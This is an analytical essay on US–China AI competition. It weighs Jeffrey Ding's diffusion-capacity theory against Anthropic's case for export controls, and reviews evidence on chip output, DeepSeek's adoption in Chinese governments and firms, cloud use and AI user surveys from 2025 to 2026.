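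David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who also favours strict controls, compares American and Chinese chip output by converting both into equivalents of Nvidia's B300 chip. He gives about 6.89 million for the American side in 2026 and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei. The American figure is about 132,000 a week, so Huawei's output for the year equals roughly a week of American production. ChinaTalk reaches the same comparison from Huawei's plan to ship 750,000 chips.

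Chinese companies also buy foreign chips, so domestic output isn't their whole supply. ETO cites a June 2026 report that large Chinese technology firms were increasingly buying B300s directly, despite the export controls. Even so, a shortage of this size makes it harder to train a model that beats the best American ones and to serve a good model to millions of businesses. In Ding's terms, it limits both innovation capacity and diffusion capacity.

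### Could a small lead be decisive?

Ding's theory suggests that being a few months behind the frontier matters little for the national economy. Michael Horowitz, another fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, similarly argues about V4 that a second-best model can be very valuable if it is cheap, open and good enough. Anthropic's argument leads to the opposite conclusion.

Like Ding's critics in the national security community, Amodei thought that AI that helps build better AI could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. He expected such systems to require millions of chips, so export controls could determine whether China could get enough chips to build them. He also warned that if the two countries had equally good AI, China might put more talent and money into military uses and gain a commanding lead.

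Anthropic returned to the subject in May 2026 with a policy paper on two scenarios for 2028. Its main argument, as summarized in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, is that democracies must defend their lead in computing power or risk an AI era shaped by authoritarian regimes. Anthropic also rejects the idea that AI will spread slowly, predicting that a military could field a new model's abilities "in weeks, not years". Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls because it sells models that compete with Chinese ones, though this doesn't make its argument wrong.

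Ding replied in ChinAI that year. He first mocked the date, asking why a transformation due in 2026 or 2027 had moved to 2028. This objection is weaker than he suggests, because Amodei's original window ran to the end of 2027.

His historical argument is stronger. Ding says he has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, and all of them took a long time to spread. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, and it mattered more for communication, transport and logistics than for spectacular weapons. He also denies that China would adopt AI faster if its models were equally good. In support, he cites his earlier work on the diffusion deficit and repeats the cloud computing comparison he used before DeepSeek. In a forthcoming article, he argues that China is well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between its military and civilian industry.

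Ding accepts that AI could differ from earlier technologies if it speeds up its own development. In response, he cites an experiment in which three OpenAI engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time, they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code, and their main job became designing the environment the AI agents worked in and checking what the agents did. Ding argues that if three people at a leading laboratory had to reorganize their work this much, a whole economy or military will need far longer to adapt.

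But an AI laboratory can use AI in its own research before the rest of the economy changes. OpenAI's engineers did reorganize, and they got their product. The experiment is therefore good evidence that adoption elsewhere will take time, but it does little to rule out a lead that grows inside one company. McGuire thinks such a lead may already be growing, because American firms use AI to develop their next models.

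Ding's argument applies better to what happens after such a lead appears. A company with much better AI would still have to get it into factories, hospitals and armies. America's advantage in training engineers would matter less if the new systems could adapt themselves to most local work. Otherwise, China could remain several months behind at the frontier without losing much economically.

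## How far has DeepSeek spread through China's economy? The evidence from 2025 and 2026

If China can trail the frontier by several months without losing much economically, its gains from AI depend on how many firms use the available models. In March 2025, Ding told Kaiser Kuo in *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* that countries need good channels between their Silicon Valleys and "their Iowa Cities", meaning places like the Midwestern town where he grew up. The first reports of DeepSeek's spread were mostly about government offices and hospitals.

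### The rush of early 2025

In February 2025 the Financial Times described a nationwide push to use DeepSeek's models everywhere from hospitals to local governments. A Chinese think tank counted 72 provincial and city governments that had "fully deployed" DeepSeek by early March, and other reports named the Chinese military as an early user. Ding cited and questioned these claims in *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, the 28 July 2025 issue of his newsletter.

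Mainland China has 31 provincial-level governments and more than 290 larger cities, so 72 governments is a little over a fifth of the total. That is fast adoption for a model released on 20 January. But the figure counts only governments that had a model in place, and six weeks is a short time for an office to change how it works.

Some of the uses were real. Local governments used DeepSeek to improve telephone hotlines, analyse data and interpret policies for residents. Beijing's Haidian district, known for its universities and technology firms, deployed AI software to help teachers prepare lessons. Public enthusiasm grew after television showed President Xi Jinping shaking hands with DeepSeek's founder. According to *AI juggernaut*, grandparents were suddenly keen to try chatbots, but the excitement later faded and many users complained that the models made things up. In July 2025 the Carnegie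 Endowment (2025) judged that DeepSeek's breakthrough had accelerated adoption but also raised questions about whether China's AI strategy was economically viable.

### Who ran R1 best

Because R1 is open-weight, other companies can sell access to it. SuperCLUE, a Chinese organization that tests language models, compared 18 of these services, and Ding published a translation of the comparison in ChinAI on 24 February 2025. Finadium's *DeepSeek-R1 stability on 3rd party platforms* reports that foreign services, including Perplexity and Together AI, did better than Chinese ones such as SiliconFlow. Ding argued that the American AI ecosystem could therefore benefit more from R1 than the Chinese one.

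The test took place within weeks of R1's release, when Chinese hosts were struggling with sudden demand. One of their problems, failed requests, had largely gone by December. A Chinese industry group monitored public cloud services through the year for AIIA's *2025 Large Model Service Performance Report*. The success rate for R1 requests rose from 87.0% in February to 99.6% in December, so failures fell from about one request in eight to one in 270.

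Speed improved less. R1's average output doubled to about 37 tokens a second, while the group measured 96 on Amazon's cloud and 114 on Google's. At those rates, 5,000 tokens of reasoning would take more than two minutes on the average service and less than one on either American cloud. The longer wait is tolerable for a clerk drafting a letter, but it adds up when a firm uses a model to process thousands of documents.

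### Too early to tell, and the matter of the cloud

By late April, Ding was more cautious than his remark about R1 might suggest. He told Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that DeepSeek had a lot of momentum and hype, but it was "still too early to tell" how well China would adopt AI at scale. He regarded this uncertainty as normal for a general-purpose technology.

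Ding did name one obstacle, which was that many Chinese companies still did not use cloud computing. He called it an enabling technology for putting AI models into business processes. A firm that already keeps its records and software in the cloud can connect a model to them fairly easily and pay only for what it uses, while a firm without the cloud has to buy hardware and find someone to run it. Ding also repeated that the United States was better placed to train ordinary AI engineers, and suggested training more through community colleges and certificate programmes.

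Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* gives newer cloud figures than Ding's. In the second quarter of 2025, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held about 63% of the global cloud market, and Chinese providers held 8%. These figures measure sales, and American providers sell worldwide, so they do not mean that American firms use the cloud eight times as much as Chinese firms.

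Chinese providers' share of the world cloud market gives a rough idea of Chinese demand, because they serve most of their home market. China produces about a sixth of the world's output, so if its firms bought cloud services in proportion, its providers should hold roughly 17% of the market even without foreign customers. They hold about half that. Lower prices in China probably explain part of the shortfall, and the figure excludes private data centres. Still, the shortfall is consistent with Ding's view that Chinese firms are behind in using the cloud.

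### What happened to the all-in-one machines

The early reports rarely explained how city governments and state-owned companies install language models. Ding pointed out in his July newsletter that they mostly bought all-in-one machines from hardware makers such as H3C and IEIT Systems, a subsidiary of the server company Inspur, rather than subscribing to an online service. The machines appeal to these buyers because they keep data on the premises and supposedly work once plugged in.

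Ding's newsletter centred on his translation of a Leiphone investigation by Erica Zhao, which found that demand had fallen sharply. In early March, sellers complained that too few enquiries led to orders, and from April the enquiries themselves fell from hundreds a day to little more than ten. Leiphone asked industry insiders about repeat orders and found only one leading vendor with any, from a research institute that bought two more machines. One saleswoman said the first buyers were stuck with their problems and new ones had become more cautious.

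Ding concluded that the machines had not spread past the early adopters, and he gave several reasons. Vendors often announced that a machine worked with an application as soon as they had a deal, and only then adapted the two to work together. Testing the system, fixing faults on site and teaching the client to use it could take months.

Hospitals show how hard the adaptation is. In a large hospital, more staff may try to use the machine at once than it can serve, and a small hospital's computer systems may be too outdated to connect to it. Vendors told Leiphone that hospital leaders often asked no questions after a demonstration. Huang Zhong, a manager who had worked on these machines for two years, said that DeepSeek alone was "obviously not enough" and that many sectors need a large model combined with several small ones that are good at particular tasks.

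Ding thought the state-owned enterprises and local governments that bought first wanted to boast that they had adopted DeepSeek. They paid little attention to the software, or to whether they needed the full model or one of the smaller, distilled versions that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. The full model needs much more expensive hardware. It has 671 billion parameters and takes up 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so it needs at least seven chips with 96 gigabytes of memory each, and in practice a server with eight. A distilled version with 32 billion parameters fits on one such chip. According to Leiphone, the full version sold poorly and vendors were competing for scattered orders of cheaper machines.

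The best-selling vendors were established companies with connections to state-owned enterprises, banks and other big buyers. Ding explained that China relied on this channel because Chinese companies are reluctant to pay for software, and a model sold inside a machine looks like hardware. That reluctance comes partly from the 2000s, when pirated copies were common. He thought the machines could still become a lasting route for diffusion, but a slow one, because the projects that worked used industry-specific models and the customer's own data.

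This is good evidence against treating the announcements of early 2025 as proof of wide use. It is weaker evidence about Chinese firms in general, because nearly all of it comes from one trade-press article about one sales channel. Small private firms were never the main customers for these machines, and the vendors' accounts leave out companies that rent DeepSeek through a cloud service or whose staff use an app on their phones. Enquiries may have fallen partly because buyers moved to those cheaper options.

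The lack of repeat orders is also weak evidence that the machines were little used. A hospital that bought a server in March had little reason to buy another by July, even if doctors used the first one every day. Leiphone's interviews with sellers could not establish how often people used the machines.

### The AI Plus plan

On 26 August 2025, a month after Ding's newsletter, the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan for bringing AI into science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. It set targets of more than 70% adoption of intelligent devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The government first outlined the idea in a 2024 work report, before DeepSeek became famous, according to Kong and Li (2026) in *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”*. They add that the recommendations for China's next five-year plan formalized the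 idea and defined AI as a general-purpose technology. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that AI Plus is China's biggest AI policy of recent years and that Xi thinks AI can help a huge number of industries.

China's leaders have therefore adopted much of Ding's diagnosis, so the older data on the diffusion deficit are a less reliable guide to the future. But the targets are vague, and the State Council did not say whether the 70% refers to people, firms or devices. If a new phone with a built-in assistant counts as an intelligent device, China could reach the target through ordinary phone sales without any factory changing how it works.

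As with high-speed rail, the government can order its own offices and state-owned companies to buy AI. But Leiphone's report shows that a manager under pressure to adopt AI can satisfy superiors just by buying a machine. The plan would be stronger evidence against Ding's theory if private firms under no such pressure also adopted AI because it made them money.

### Counting users in China and the United States

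China's most impressive adoption figures are for individuals. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body that surveys internet use, counted about 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, up from 249 million a year earlier. The 2025 figure was roughly 43% of the population. In the United States, the Pew Research Center found in early 2025 that 34% of adults had ever used ChatGPT. The two surveys asked about different products at different times, so they cannot show which country is ahead, but the Chinese figures strongly suggest that ordinary people there are not slow to try AI.

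Ding's theory is about firms, though, and the best-known American figure for firms is much lower. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. In autumn 2025, about 10% said they had recently used it to produce goods or services. When the bureau widened the question to include any business function, the share rose to about 17%. That change in wording raised the figure by more than a year of growth normally would, so comparing countries whose statisticians ask different questions can be misleading.

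The 43% and 17% figures also don't show that China is ahead. The Chinese figure counts people, including students who use a chatbot for homework, while the American one counts firms and gives a corner shop the same weight as Walmart. A fair comparison would require asking firms of similar size in both countries the same question about regular use.

Several analysts nonetheless believe that China is deploying AI widely. In *China is betting on spreading AI*, Diana Choyleva (2026) of the research firm Enodo Economics argues that China is showing it can pursue frontier AI and deploy it widely at the same time. She thinks this may matter more to her Asian readers than who has the smartest model. Wu (2026), in *Are the US’ AI models better than China’s?*, sees China cutting into the profits of premium AI with models that are cheap and good enough for mass adoption. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute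 for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen discusses a forthcoming paper with Meg Rithmire of Harvard Business School that calls China's approach "diffusion-forward".

These writers largely share Ding's premise but take a more favourable view of China. They disagree with him about whether Chinese firms can carry out the strategy. A low price and strong government support are reasons to expect adoption to rise, but firms still have to adapt the technology to their own work.

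### Open weights help foreign firms too

Open weights lower the cost of adoption in both China and the United States, since a firm pays no licence fee and can switch hosts if the price goes up. Microsoft, Google and Amazon quickly offered R1 on their cloud services, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*, so American firms could use it without sending data to DeepSeek. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025) described Silicon Valley start-ups building on Chinese open models such as Alibaba's Qwen.

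Whether a free model helps China or the United States more depends partly on how many firms in each country can use it. To take invented numbers, suppose 40% of firms in one country and 20% in another already employ an engineer able to install the model. If half of those firms adopt it, adoption rises by 20 percentage points in the first country and 10 in the second. Ding uses this reasoning to claim that the United States could gain more from R1 than China could.

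The argument leaves out what firms could use before R1. An American company that wanted a strong model in January 2025 could already buy one from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so R1 mostly saved it money. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, and for many Chinese companies DeepSeek was the first model of that quality they could easily use. The improvement was probably larger for them than for American companies, even if fewer had the staff to take advantage of it.

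American politics may also limit the benefit to American firms. In August 2026, CNA's *Chinese AI models at the centre of growing divide in Silicon Valley* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had questioned whether Chinese developers were "using stolen materials", and that Beijing had objected to American threats of restrictions. If the United States restricted Chinese models, American firms would lose a cheap option that Chinese firms would still have.

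### Ding's position in 2026

Ding became more worried about the United States in 2026, but he did not move towards the more favourable view of China. In an interview published early that year, the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), he contrasted a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades with the "innovation sprint" that many American security officials have in mind.

He gave the Trump administration some credit for recognizing in its AI action plan that slow adoption is the main bottleneck. But he compared the plan to treating a sprained ankle while the patient bleeds out, and said the administration had done far more damage than good to America's ability to spread AI over the coming decades. The United States could therefore lose its advantage even if China's diffusion capacity stayed the same, and evidence about DeepSeek would not show that loss.

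In April 2026 Ding marked the eighth year of ChinAI with an issue on eight things he had learned about China's AI ecosystem. He did not soften his view of China's diffusion capacity when he replied to Anthropic the following month.

In an issue of his newsletter that summer, *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, Ding summarized a Chinese report on ByteDance's Doubao, which lost 6 million average monthly users after introducing paid plans costing from 68 to 5,088 yuan. Doubao had more than 150 million monthly users in 2025, so the loss was probably no more than 4%, and some of those who stayed hoped for higher prices. This is a small piece of evidence, and a company deciding whether to pay for AI across its whole business has more to consider than an individual user. But the reluctance to pay that Ding had used to explain the all-in-one machines may be weaker when people find the software useful.
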